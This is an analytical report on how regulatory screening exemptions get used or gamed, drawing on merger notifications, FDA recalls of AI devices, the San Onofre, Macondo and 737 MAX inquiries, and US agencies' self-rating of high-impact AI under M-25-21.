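In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the exemption changed merger activity but disputes that it did harm. Wollmann treated firms with the same industry code as competitors, but these codes are broad. Stapp cites 19 cartel cases in which the code had seemed to match a real market. In 16 of them, the industry was at least ten times the size of the market the cartel affected. Firms might also have bought more small competitors because they no longer feared a mistaken investigation. Wollmann acknowledges that his results don't show whether the costs of the exemption exceed its benefits.

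Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, provides better evidence of harm. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they choose among nearby clinics, and a merger worth a few million dollars can leave all the clinics in a town with one owner. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of which required notification. When a reported deal would have created a highly concentrated local market, the authorities made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. They almost never did so for similar exempt deals.

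After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Each deal was exempt because the company's price was below the general rule's threshold, which did not account for the effect on patients. An AI screen that uses a model's size or a project's budget as its cutoff could likewise exempt harmful systems.

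Firms also revealed less about their deals once they no longer had to report them. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* reports that about 60% of mergers had no published value, so Wollmann's 2019 study had left them out. After 2001, these mergers became more common relative to those with published values, and mergers between competitors rose among them too. Lawyers had warned clients that an announcement could alert the authorities. Including these deals more than doubled the estimate of how much business exempt mergers between competitors had affected.

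### Recalls of AI medical devices

Researchers can use medical devices to test whether AI products backed by less evidence fare worse later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k), under which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that a gap in the evidence for one device can therefore carry over to the devices that cite it as their equivalent.

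*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% range 1.6 to 4.7) after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

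The makers used a route that the rules offered them. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether anyone had misdescribed a device to qualify for it, so their study does not show gaming. Because nearly all the devices went through the same route, the study also can't show how many recalls a stricter route would have prevented.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 had recalls. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher rate than standalone software (12.1% against 2.1%). After adjustment for this and other differences, a typical device's estimated chance of recall within a year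 was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. A missing clinical study may be a warning sign, but some of the higher recall rate probably comes from the kinds of device that lack one.

Recalls also depend on who is looking for faults. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them, which would lead to more recalls even if their products were no worse.

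### Motive and unrecorded harm

A pile-up shows that something happened at the cutoff but not why each person acted. A Colombian official who lowered a score in exchange for a vote and one who thought the formula unfair to a poor family could have left identical records. Camacho and Conover accept that the manipulation may have done some good if the families who benefited were in need. The totals also can't identify individuals. In the invented example, about 240 of the 760 forms just below the cutoff didn't belong there, but the other 520 came from submitters who were entitled to the light route. Bunching can therefore justify inspecting those forms but not punishing the people who filed them.

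Harm is even harder to measure when nobody records it. A device gets recalled only after somebody notices a fault, so a device with unnoticed faults can have a clean record. Wollmann could measure what happened after exempt dialysis mergers because patient survival data existed whether or not anyone had reviewed the deal. Many AI systems have no equivalent data. If a hiring tool rejects good applicants, the employer never sees how well they would have worked, and the applicants may not know that software was involved.

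## What accident inquiries found about reviews that were skipped

Large datasets seldom show why people answered screening questions as they did. Accident inquiries can reveal more about their reasons, because investigators read internal documents and question the people who made the decisions. Official inquiries have examined three projects that failed after getting a lighter review than they might have had: a nuclear plant in California, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and a passenger jet.

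### San Onofre: a screen that the plant ran itself

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor based on a safety analysis report, which describes how the plant works and how its designers calculated that it was safe. Plants often need changes, and a 1962 rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator decide which ones require the NRC's approval in advance.

The operator first screens a change to see whether it could adversely affect anything the safety report describes. If it could, the operator writes an evaluation against eight criteria. It must apply for a licence amendment if the change alters the operating limits in the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

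- increase the frequency or the consequences of a known type of accident more than minimally;
- increase the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment more than minimally;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- depart from a method of calculation that the safety report describes.

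When an operator applies for an amendment, the NRC publishes the request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and NRC staff write their own safety evaluation. If the operator does not apply, it goes ahead with the change. It sends the NRC a brief summary within two years, but only if the change got as far as a written evaluation. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014), operators conduct about 475 screenings per reactor each year but only about five evaluations.

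Southern California Edison used this rule to replace the steam generators at the two reactors it ran at San Onofre. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and turns the water around them into steam. The tube walls also keep radioactive water out of the rest of the plant. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the replacements, which were as tall as the old ones but had 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more.

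Edison's screening identified three matters that needed evaluation, all of them changes in how engineers calculated stresses, earthquake loads or the thinning of tube walls. Edison therefore marked the first seven criteria, which concern physical changes, as "N/A". It answered "no" to the eighth, which concerns methods, and concluded that it could install the generators without an amendment. It did seek approval for some related changes to the operating limits.

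An NRC team inspected this package in 2009, at about the time installation began, and found nothing wrong. The package was one of 35 items the team inspected in about two weeks. The inspector responsible for it was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and remembered spending two or three days on it. At the national average, a plant with two reactors would carry out about 2,850 screenings in the three years between such inspections. The team looked at 15 changes that Edison had screened out, or about one for every 190 screenings at that average rate.

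In January 2012, less than a year after Edison finished installing the second reactor's new generators, one of them leaked. Inspectors found that more than 100 of that reactor's tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Edison estimated that a member of the public could have received 0.00005 millirem of radiation; the annual limit is 100 millirem. The reactors never restarted, and in June 2013 Edison announced it would close them permanently.

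### Whether Edison needed approval

The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared Edison's screening with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the screening didn't list. Two NRC specialists who reviewed the package for the inquiry criticised unsupported general claims, such as that the new materials were "a vast improvement". One said the package would have given him no reasonable assurance that the plant could pass an inspection.

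These findings don't prove that Edison needed an amendment. Some of the 14 changes might have passed the screening if Edison had listed them. The NRC couldn't find out, because the rule doesn't require operators to keep records of changes they screen out. In 2014 the acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he couldn't conclude whether Edison had needed an amendment.

The screen also depended on an incomplete description of the old plant. The tubes wore out because a design error had led engineers to underestimate the severity of the steam and water flow inside the generators. But the safety report didn't say how engineers had modelled that flow for the original generators. One NRC inspector explained that Edison could not depart from a method that the report didn't contain. The criterion on methods therefore didn't cover the calculation that mattered most. AI screens that check only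 whether a new version differs from the approved one have the same weakness if the original file omits something important.

The NRC formally ruled on a petition from an environmental group in October 2015. In its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the agency determined that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule and refused to order an amendment because the plant had already closed. The agency had found that Edison committed one minor violation of the rule by switching to a different computer program for some stress calculations without documenting that the NRC had approved the program for that purpose. A separate investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately withheld information from inspectors.

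The ruling is weaker on the changes missing from the screening. The panel that considered the petition accepted that the documents had shortcomings but decided it wasn't worth the further work to settle whether these were violations or would have required an amendment. The ruling is therefore based mainly on the parts of the package that inspectors had sampled.

### Whether a full review would have found the flaw

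NRC officials disagreed about this when the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed them.

| Official | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Former head of the regional office | Reviewers would have questioned a design limit of 95% steam by volume, because no other plant exceeded 90%. Knowing what it knew later, the NRC would not have approved the design. |
| Former deputy head of the regional office | The design was fundamentally flawed and the NRC would not have approved it. |
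| Deputy executive director | Reviewers could potentially have found the problem. |
| Deputy head of the regional office in 2014 | Reviewers would probably have missed it, because they may accept a model's output without finding the errors inside it. |
| Acting head of the reactor office | Reviewers would not have caught it. |

After the leak, an NRC researcher ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with Edison's model. A review might have exposed the error if it had included a calculation like this rather than only checking Edison's documents. The officials who thought a review would have caught the error already knew by then what had gone wrong.

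Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) defended the rule in the NRC's own review of the episode, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. They argued that the rule determines who must approve a change and was never meant to verify a design. Separate quality rules require an operator to establish that a design is sound before starting the screening, and the NRC had cited Edison for failing to do so. Nobody had recognised the design error, so the evaluation could not take it into account.

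This explains why honest answers could have produced the same result, but it doesn't show that an amendment review would have been useless. The authors were also assessing their own organisation. Dapas ran the regional office that had inspected San Onofre, and Dean, who headed the reactor office, later signed the ruling in Edison's favour.

Dapas and colleagues nevertheless promised more training for inspectors and a correction to a misleading sentence in the industry guidance. They also planned to remind operators to screen every relevant change in the safety report, and the NRC later issued a notice to plants on how to identify changes that need evaluation. Dapas and colleagues did not increase the time for these inspections, although one of the specialists had told the inquiry there weren't enough hours to review such a package well.

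### Whether Edison planned the project around the rule

Edison intended from early on to avoid prior approval. *Improving Like-for-like RSGs* (Olech, 2012), a trade magazine article by an Edison engineer and a Mitsubishi colleague, calls this the "major premise" of the project. The article appeared in January 2012, the month of the leak. Before the design was final, Edison did a preliminary evaluation under the rule to identify the limits the new generators had to meet.

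Designing a project to stay within an exemption can be lawful avoidance. This rule favours replacements that closely resemble the original, because the NRC has already reviewed the original. But Edison also wanted the industry's latest improvements, and Olech says that combining these with the limits presented "many challenges". A designer in that position has a reason to reject any improvement that would trigger a review, even one that would make the equipment safer.

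The main evidence on whether this happened is Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear identified in the Unit 2*, which the NRC released in edited form in March 2013. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some fixes to San Onofre plant, report shows* (2013), the report shows that officials considered design changes before installation but rejected some partly because they would have needed further regulatory approval. Friends of the Earth (2013), the group behind the petition, went further and said that Edison had known of significant design problems.

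Southern California Edison replied that the rule had never led it to reject a change meant to reduce the proportion of steam, and that Mitsubishi's analysis at the time had found the conditions in the generators acceptable. Both this denial and the newspaper's account could be accurate, because Edison mentioned only changes aimed at the proportion of steam, while the newspaper referred to "some fixes". In 2012 the NRC had announced that Edison supplied all the information about the design changes that regulations required. That is evidence against concealment by Edison, but the regulations required little information about a change that the operator had exempted.

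On this evidence, Edison organised the project to avoid a review, and the rule may have discouraged some fixes. The evidence doesn't establish that Edison knew the generators were dangerous or gave false answers to get them through.

### Macondo: an exemption that was too wide

The Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.1 million barrels of oil into the sea. BP held the lease. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan a year earlier without a detailed environmental review of the well. The agency's own exemption covered the plan, so BP didn't need to game a questionnaire to avoid that review.

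US law requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions at one of three levels. A project that is likely to have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, a long study with public comment. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment. If the project belongs to a category the agency has already judged harmless, the agency can use a categorical exclusion to skip both.

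The exclusion for Macondo covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, except in circumstances such as "relatively untested deepwater", hazardous sea floors or the use of new or unusual technology. A companion exclusion covered the drilling permits that followed. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), a White House review, dates the two exclusions to 1981 and 1986. Companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf by the end of 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. Macondo lay under almost 5,000 feet of water.

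The law also gave the agency at most 30 days to review an exploration plan and decide whether to approve it. It could approve drilling permits much faster. The Council on Environmental Quality lists four permit approvals for the well, two of which the agency granted on the day BP applied. One was dated 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion.

In *The 2010 Oil Spill*, an analysis for Congress, Alexander (2011) counts four environmental reviews by the agency that led up to the well: two impact statements, an assessment and the exclusion. Each later review relied on the earlier ones, which is a normal way to avoid repetition. But in one impact statement, the agency assumed that a large platform spill would be about 1,500 barrels, and often concluded that so little oil was unlikely to reach places where it could do serious harm. In the other, it considered spills of more than 10,000 barrels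 but still described large spills as unlikely and their effects as less than catastrophic.

BP's own plan put the worst case much higher, at 162,000 barrels a day, and said the company could handle 300,000. Another part of the agency compared the worst-case figure with BP's spill response plan while the environmental reviewers were completing the exclusion, but the figure never appeared in the environmental documents.

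A site-specific assessment might have brought these facts together. In 2000 the agency had estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days. At BP's worst-case rate, a well would spill 10 million to 19 million barrels in that time. This is a crude upper estimate, since the flow from a well usually falls over time, but it is thousands of times the assumed platform spill. A reviewer who did this calculation could have asked whether BP's response plan was credible.

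The assessment might still not have prevented the blowout, because environmental reviews examine the effects of a spill rather than the engineering of the well. The Council on Environmental Quality also did not judge whether the agency's particular studies of the Gulf were adequate, because it was looking for ways to improve the process.

Alexander concludes that the agency appears to have followed its own procedure in applying the exclusion, but notes that no court had decided whether the procedure was lawful or whether one of the exceptions applied to Macondo. A critic could argue that a well in 5,000 feet of water fell under the exception for "relatively untested deepwater", though the agency could answer that thousands of deepwater wells had made such drilling familiar. The same plan would probably have had a closer review in the eastern Gulf, which the exclusion didn't cover.

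After the spill, the agency's successor stopped using the exclusion while it reconsidered the policy. The Council on Environmental Quality also recommended that the government keep asking Congress to remove the 30-day limit. Checking whether BP had been honest would not have solved either problem. An AI screen that exempts a whole category, such as internal tools, can fail in the same way if the tools become more powerful and nobody reviews the category again. An expiry date on each exemption would force someone to review it.

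### The 737 MAX: what the regulator knew about the software

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the 737 MAX with little training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training they needed by comparing the two aircraft. Small differences required only a computer course, known as Level B, while larger ones could require flight simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, according to the September 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee.

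The depth of the technical review depended on hazard ratings. A manufacturer rates the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating requires more analysis and stronger safeguards. The FAA delegated much of the compliance checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

The software at issue was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for rare, steep turns at high speed. The House committee published notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting. According to the notes, emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. They included a proposal to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the tail. This combines two of the six forms of gaming, relabelling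 and slanted wording.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one fault could cause a crash, but MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

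In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. FAA staff on the test flights knew about it, but the agency's key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training told the inspector general they were unaware of it.

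The US Justice Department's statement of facts, which Boeing accepted as true in a January 2021 settlement, focuses on the training decision and describes how two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA group responsible for training. In November 2016, one of them learned in a simulator that MCAS could operate at low speed. The two pilots discussed this but did not correct what Boeing had told the group. In July 2017, the FAA set training at Level B in a report that did not mention MCAS, and the manuals and training materials for US airlines also omitted it.

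A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Responsibility for the misleading account remains disputed. The Justice Department prosecuted only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the extension of MCAS and that he had become a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of all four charges of wire fraud. The acquittal doesn't contradict the finding that the training group lacked accurate information, but it weakens any account that treats his intent to deceive as settled. The Justice Department said in the settlement that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it, whereas the House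 committee described a wider culture of concealment at Boeing.

The FAA's later decisions suggest what a better-informed review might have required. When it allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it insisted on software that compared two sensors and on simulator training for pilots. But its reviewers knew about the crashes by then. In 2016, even reviewers with a full description of MCAS might have accepted Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react, which matched the FAA's own guidance. Simulator training would have helped only if it had included an MCAS failure.

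### Comparing the three cases

| | San Onofre | Macondo | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who made the decision** | The operator | The regulator | The manufacturer rated the hazards; the regulator set the training |
| **Why the review was light** | The operator found that its change met none of the criteria | An old exemption covered the plan | The regulator's engineers and training staff had an incomplete account of the software |
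| **What the regulator had before the failure** | The screening package and the safety report | BP's worst-case spill figure | Knowledge of the extended software among test-flight staff |
| **Evidence of gaming** | A plan to avoid prior approval, but no finding of deceit | None, and no need for it | The company's admission, and the acquittal of the only person tried |

Only the 737 MAX case provides strong evidence of gaming. At San Onofre, the operator had motive and opportunity, but an honest mistake could explain its answers.

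In each case, somebody at the regulator had relevant information before the failure, but it did not change the decision. The NRC's inspectors had access to the safety report that listed the missing calculation methods. BP's spill figure and the news about MCAS each reached one group of officials but not the group that needed it. A company that screens its AI systems could have the same problem if its testers learn that a model has gained a new capability but nobody tells the people who assigned its risk rating.

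### Why disasters can't show how common gaming is

All three cases are in this section because something went badly wrong. Projects that went well don't attract an inquiry, whether their teams gamed the screen or answered it honestly. One disaster that followed gaming could therefore have come from 1,000 gamed projects that each had a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, or from ten that each had a one in ten chance.

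The San Onofre inquiry reported that 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule since 1989, and six had done so after a licence amendment. Officials said that replacements under the rule had caused no trouble before San Onofre. One failure in 53 doesn't show that the exemption was unsafe, and the six replacements made after an amendment are too few for a comparison. Even if they had the same failure rate, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the six failed.

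A low number of recorded violations does not prove that the answers were honest. An NRC review covering 12 years found 138 problems with the use of the rule, all of low safety significance. Operators carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, which would be close to 600,000 over that period. But inspectors examined only a small fraction of them, and they had passed the San Onofre package.

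After an accident, hindsight also makes a vague sentence in a file look more suspicious, and officials may remember doubts they didn't express at the time. Investigators rarely search the files of successful projects as carefully, so nobody knows how many contain similar sentences. To find out how often submitters game its screen, an organisation has to investigate a random sample of exempt projects as thoroughly as it would a failure. The NRC's routine inspections could not provide such a rate, because its manual told inspectors to choose a "smart" sample of the items that seemed most important to safety instead of a random one.

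## What public records show about governments that classify their own AI

Some governments publicly list their AI systems, so outsiders can see how an agency has rated a system and notice when the rating changes. Without these lists, they would usually have to wait for an inquiry to open the agency's files after an accident. US federal agencies have published thousands of entries, and a deadline in April 2026 gave them a reason to reconsider their ratings.

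### How US agencies decide what is high-impact

The rules are in a White House memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which officials usually call M-25-21. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

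- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

The memo does not define "a principal basis". A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. Under a footnote, though, AI that is part of a decision process in one of these areas does not qualify if the decision doesn't rest on its output. The rating therefore depends on how officials use the output, which outsiders can rarely observe. The previous administration's test was broader, covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

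Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. To override the presumption, an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing that the use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse this decision later but doesn't have to approve it first. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which may make them reluctant to overrule a low rating. The agency must publish a summary of each override and its justification.

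The presumption also leaves a gap because it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the categories. An official who thinks a tool does not meet that condition could argue that the presumption never applied and that there is nothing to document.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public. They had until 3 April 2026 to do all this for systems already in use, or else stop using them. An agency can lawfully avoid some or all of these duties in four ways:

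| Route | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the use as not high-impact | The use doesn't meet the definition | An agency official, who must notify the chief AI officer if the use is on the presumed list |
| Run it as a pilot | Limited scale and duration, a chance to opt out where possible, and safeguards where practicable | The chief AI officer, who certifies the pilot |
| Obtain a waiver | A safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The chief AI officer, who must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year |
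| Take it out of operation | The agency stops using it | The agency |

A waiver requires the most paperwork and draws attention to the missing safeguard, so agencies have little reason to request one if they can defend a low rating. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agency compliance plans and found none that disclosed an approved waiver.

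### What the 2025 inventory contains

Every federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses each year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the combined inventory, including 445 that agencies rated high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports another 110 that were presumed high-impact but that agencies judged not to be. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the same figures for both groups. Agencies therefore decided that about a fifth of the 555 uses in the two groups were not high-impact.

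The proportion of high-impact uses varies widely between agencies:

| Agency | All uses | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 |
| Justice | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 |
| Energy | 340 | 29 |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 425 | 1 |

Some of this variation exists because the agencies do different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research. But agencies may also interpret the definition differently. Many justified an override by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said this can be very hard to determine. She said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That question would also leave less room for slanted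 answers, although it would send many more systems to review.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses rated as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent rating in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Eight other uses gained the high-impact rating. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. The downgrades aren't evidence of gaming, because OMB had narrowed the definition between the two inventories and an honest official applying the new one would also have downgraded some systems.

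Homeland Security downgraded systems even under the older, broader test. It first classed 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights in 2024, but its final figure was 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

The inventory has less information about safeguards. AI Analytics finds that for each required safeguard, agencies left the field blank for about 71% of high-impact uses, and that only 16 of the 445 uses had an established appeal process. These figures overstate the gap because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to complete the fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Brookings provides a fairer measure, finding that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. People outside an agency can't tell whether a blank field means that the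 agency skipped the work.

### What changed at the April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and compared their new inventories with earlier ones. Agencies responded in several ways:

- **Completing the safeguards.** Veterans Affairs filled in the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.
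- **Withdrawing systems.** Veterans Affairs also moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage.
- **Lowering ratings.** The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for a records management system.
- **Continuing with gaps.** NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The EPA's remaining deployed high-impact use also didn't meet all the requirements.
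- **Publishing nothing new.** The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates when the article appeared.

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, so they did not have to do anything to meet the deadline.

If Veterans Affairs really stopped using the four systems, it did what the memo intended and reduced the risk. If staff kept using any of them under a new label, the change was gaming. The inventory doesn't show which happened, but login records could.

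FedScoop also found a waiver for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had waived the independent review but also rated the tool as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a waiver. This looks more like confusion than strategy, and suggests some of the other odd entries may also be mistakes.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

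When an agency lowers a rating, outsiders have to ask both whether the new rating is right and why the agency changed it. An agency may correct a real mistake only because a deadline is approaching, or adopt a wrong rating in good faith. Several kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | More consistent with a correction | More consistent with an evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Describes how staff use the output | Absent, or only repeats the wording of the rule |
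| Timing | Follows a review or a change to the system | Comes just as a duty takes effect |
| Similar systems | All get the same rating | Only those with unfinished safeguards move |
| Direction of changes | Some ratings go up | All ratings go down |
| Safeguard records | Remain available | Disappear along with the rating |
| Actual use | Staff check other evidence and sometimes disagree with the AI | Staff nearly always follow the AI |

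Actual use matters most for whether the rating is right, because the definition depends on it. The other evidence mainly concerns motive.

The two uses at Oak Ridge were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that works inside office software, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own AI assistants. The original high rating for Copilot for Microsoft 365 may well have been a mistake. OMB lets agencies report common office uses collectively unless they are high-impact, and its list of such uses includes drafting documents, summarising reports and searching for information. A laboratory that uses the assistant in these ways would seldom base a consequential decision on it. The rating may have been cautious, since the definition of high-impact AI mentions sensitive and classified information.

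Vought's memo may not bind Oak Ridge, a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor, because it uses a legal definition of "agency" that excludes such facilities. The Energy Department included the laboratory's systems in its inventory anyway.

Other evidence is less reassuring, because both ratings changed around the deadline and the change exempted all the department's deployed high-impact uses from the safeguards. The department didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Copilot Studio is also harder to rate than an office assistant because its impact depends on what people build with it. An assistant that answers questions about the canteen is harmless, but one that advises on access to a secure building could be high-impact.

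The Department of Energy relies heavily on system owners to screen their own AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) says that a working group wrote a checklist for identifying high-impact uses, and that the department works with each system's owner "based on self-reporting". Central staff also check the inventory before sending it to OMB. They could settle most of the doubt about Oak Ridge by publishing the reason for each change and a list of the assistants that staff built with Copilot Studio.

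On this evidence, the new rating for Copilot for Microsoft 365 is probably correct and the one for Copilot Studio is uncertain. The timing justifies questions but doesn't establish a motive, because a deadline also prompts honest officials to check old entries.

### How the personnel office reads "principal basis"

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal government, has interpreted the test in the most detail. On 27 August, its director warned agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that they might be compromising efficiency and quality by not using AI. Agencies must also cut the average time to hire to 80 days.

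In the office's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review justifies the decision. If officials in practice merely approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact.

| Use of AI | Typically not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
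| Drafting job announcements | An official reviews and revises the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Checking CVs against minimum qualifications | An official examines the full application and bases the decision on it | Officials ratify the AI's conclusions without reviewing the record |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and justifies the result from the record | Nobody can trace or review how the AI produced the scores |

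An official can't lower the rating just by adding a signature, because the file must contain evidence of independent judgement. The office tells agencies to check accuracy by sampling, and to reconsider a low rating if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described.

But the conditions conflict with the main reason for using AI, which is to save time. Suppose a vacancy attracts 300 applicants and each full application takes ten minutes to read. An official who reads them all, as the guidance requires, spends 50 hours. If the system's log shows that the official finished in five hours, each application got one minute on average, and the AI's summary probably determined most of the results. An agency could use these logs to test its own low ratings. It could also have a second official judge a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's output.

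The guidance includes model wording for overriding the presumption, with a blank for the facts of the workflow, a box to tick for "not high-impact", and a warning that only documented facts can overcome the presumption. Some officials may simply copy this wording, as with the EU's practical examples. The Office of Personnel Management says the guidance reflects its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and that the memo prevails if the two conflict.

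In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review CVs and score applicants, and rated it high-impact. ICE had retired the program by July. Under the August guidance, an agency could introduce a similar tool without the safeguards if officials reviewed the applications and could trace each score.

### Homeland Security's changing ratings

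The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, accounts for a large share of the overrides. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that the tool produces only standardised address data, which isn't a principal basis for any decision. That could be correct if officers confirm an address from other sources before acting, but if they go straight there, the tool's output determines whose home they visit.

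The department updated its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that it had generally filled in the safeguard sections for high-impact uses but had also changed several ratings and deployment stages:

| System | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | From high-impact to presumed but judged not | None; the department also deleted the safeguard information |
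| Consular Consolidated Database | From high-impact to presumed but judged not | Officers use it as an advanced search of visa applicants' data, and its output isn't a principal basis |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | From deployed back to pilot | None; the department also deleted the safeguard information |
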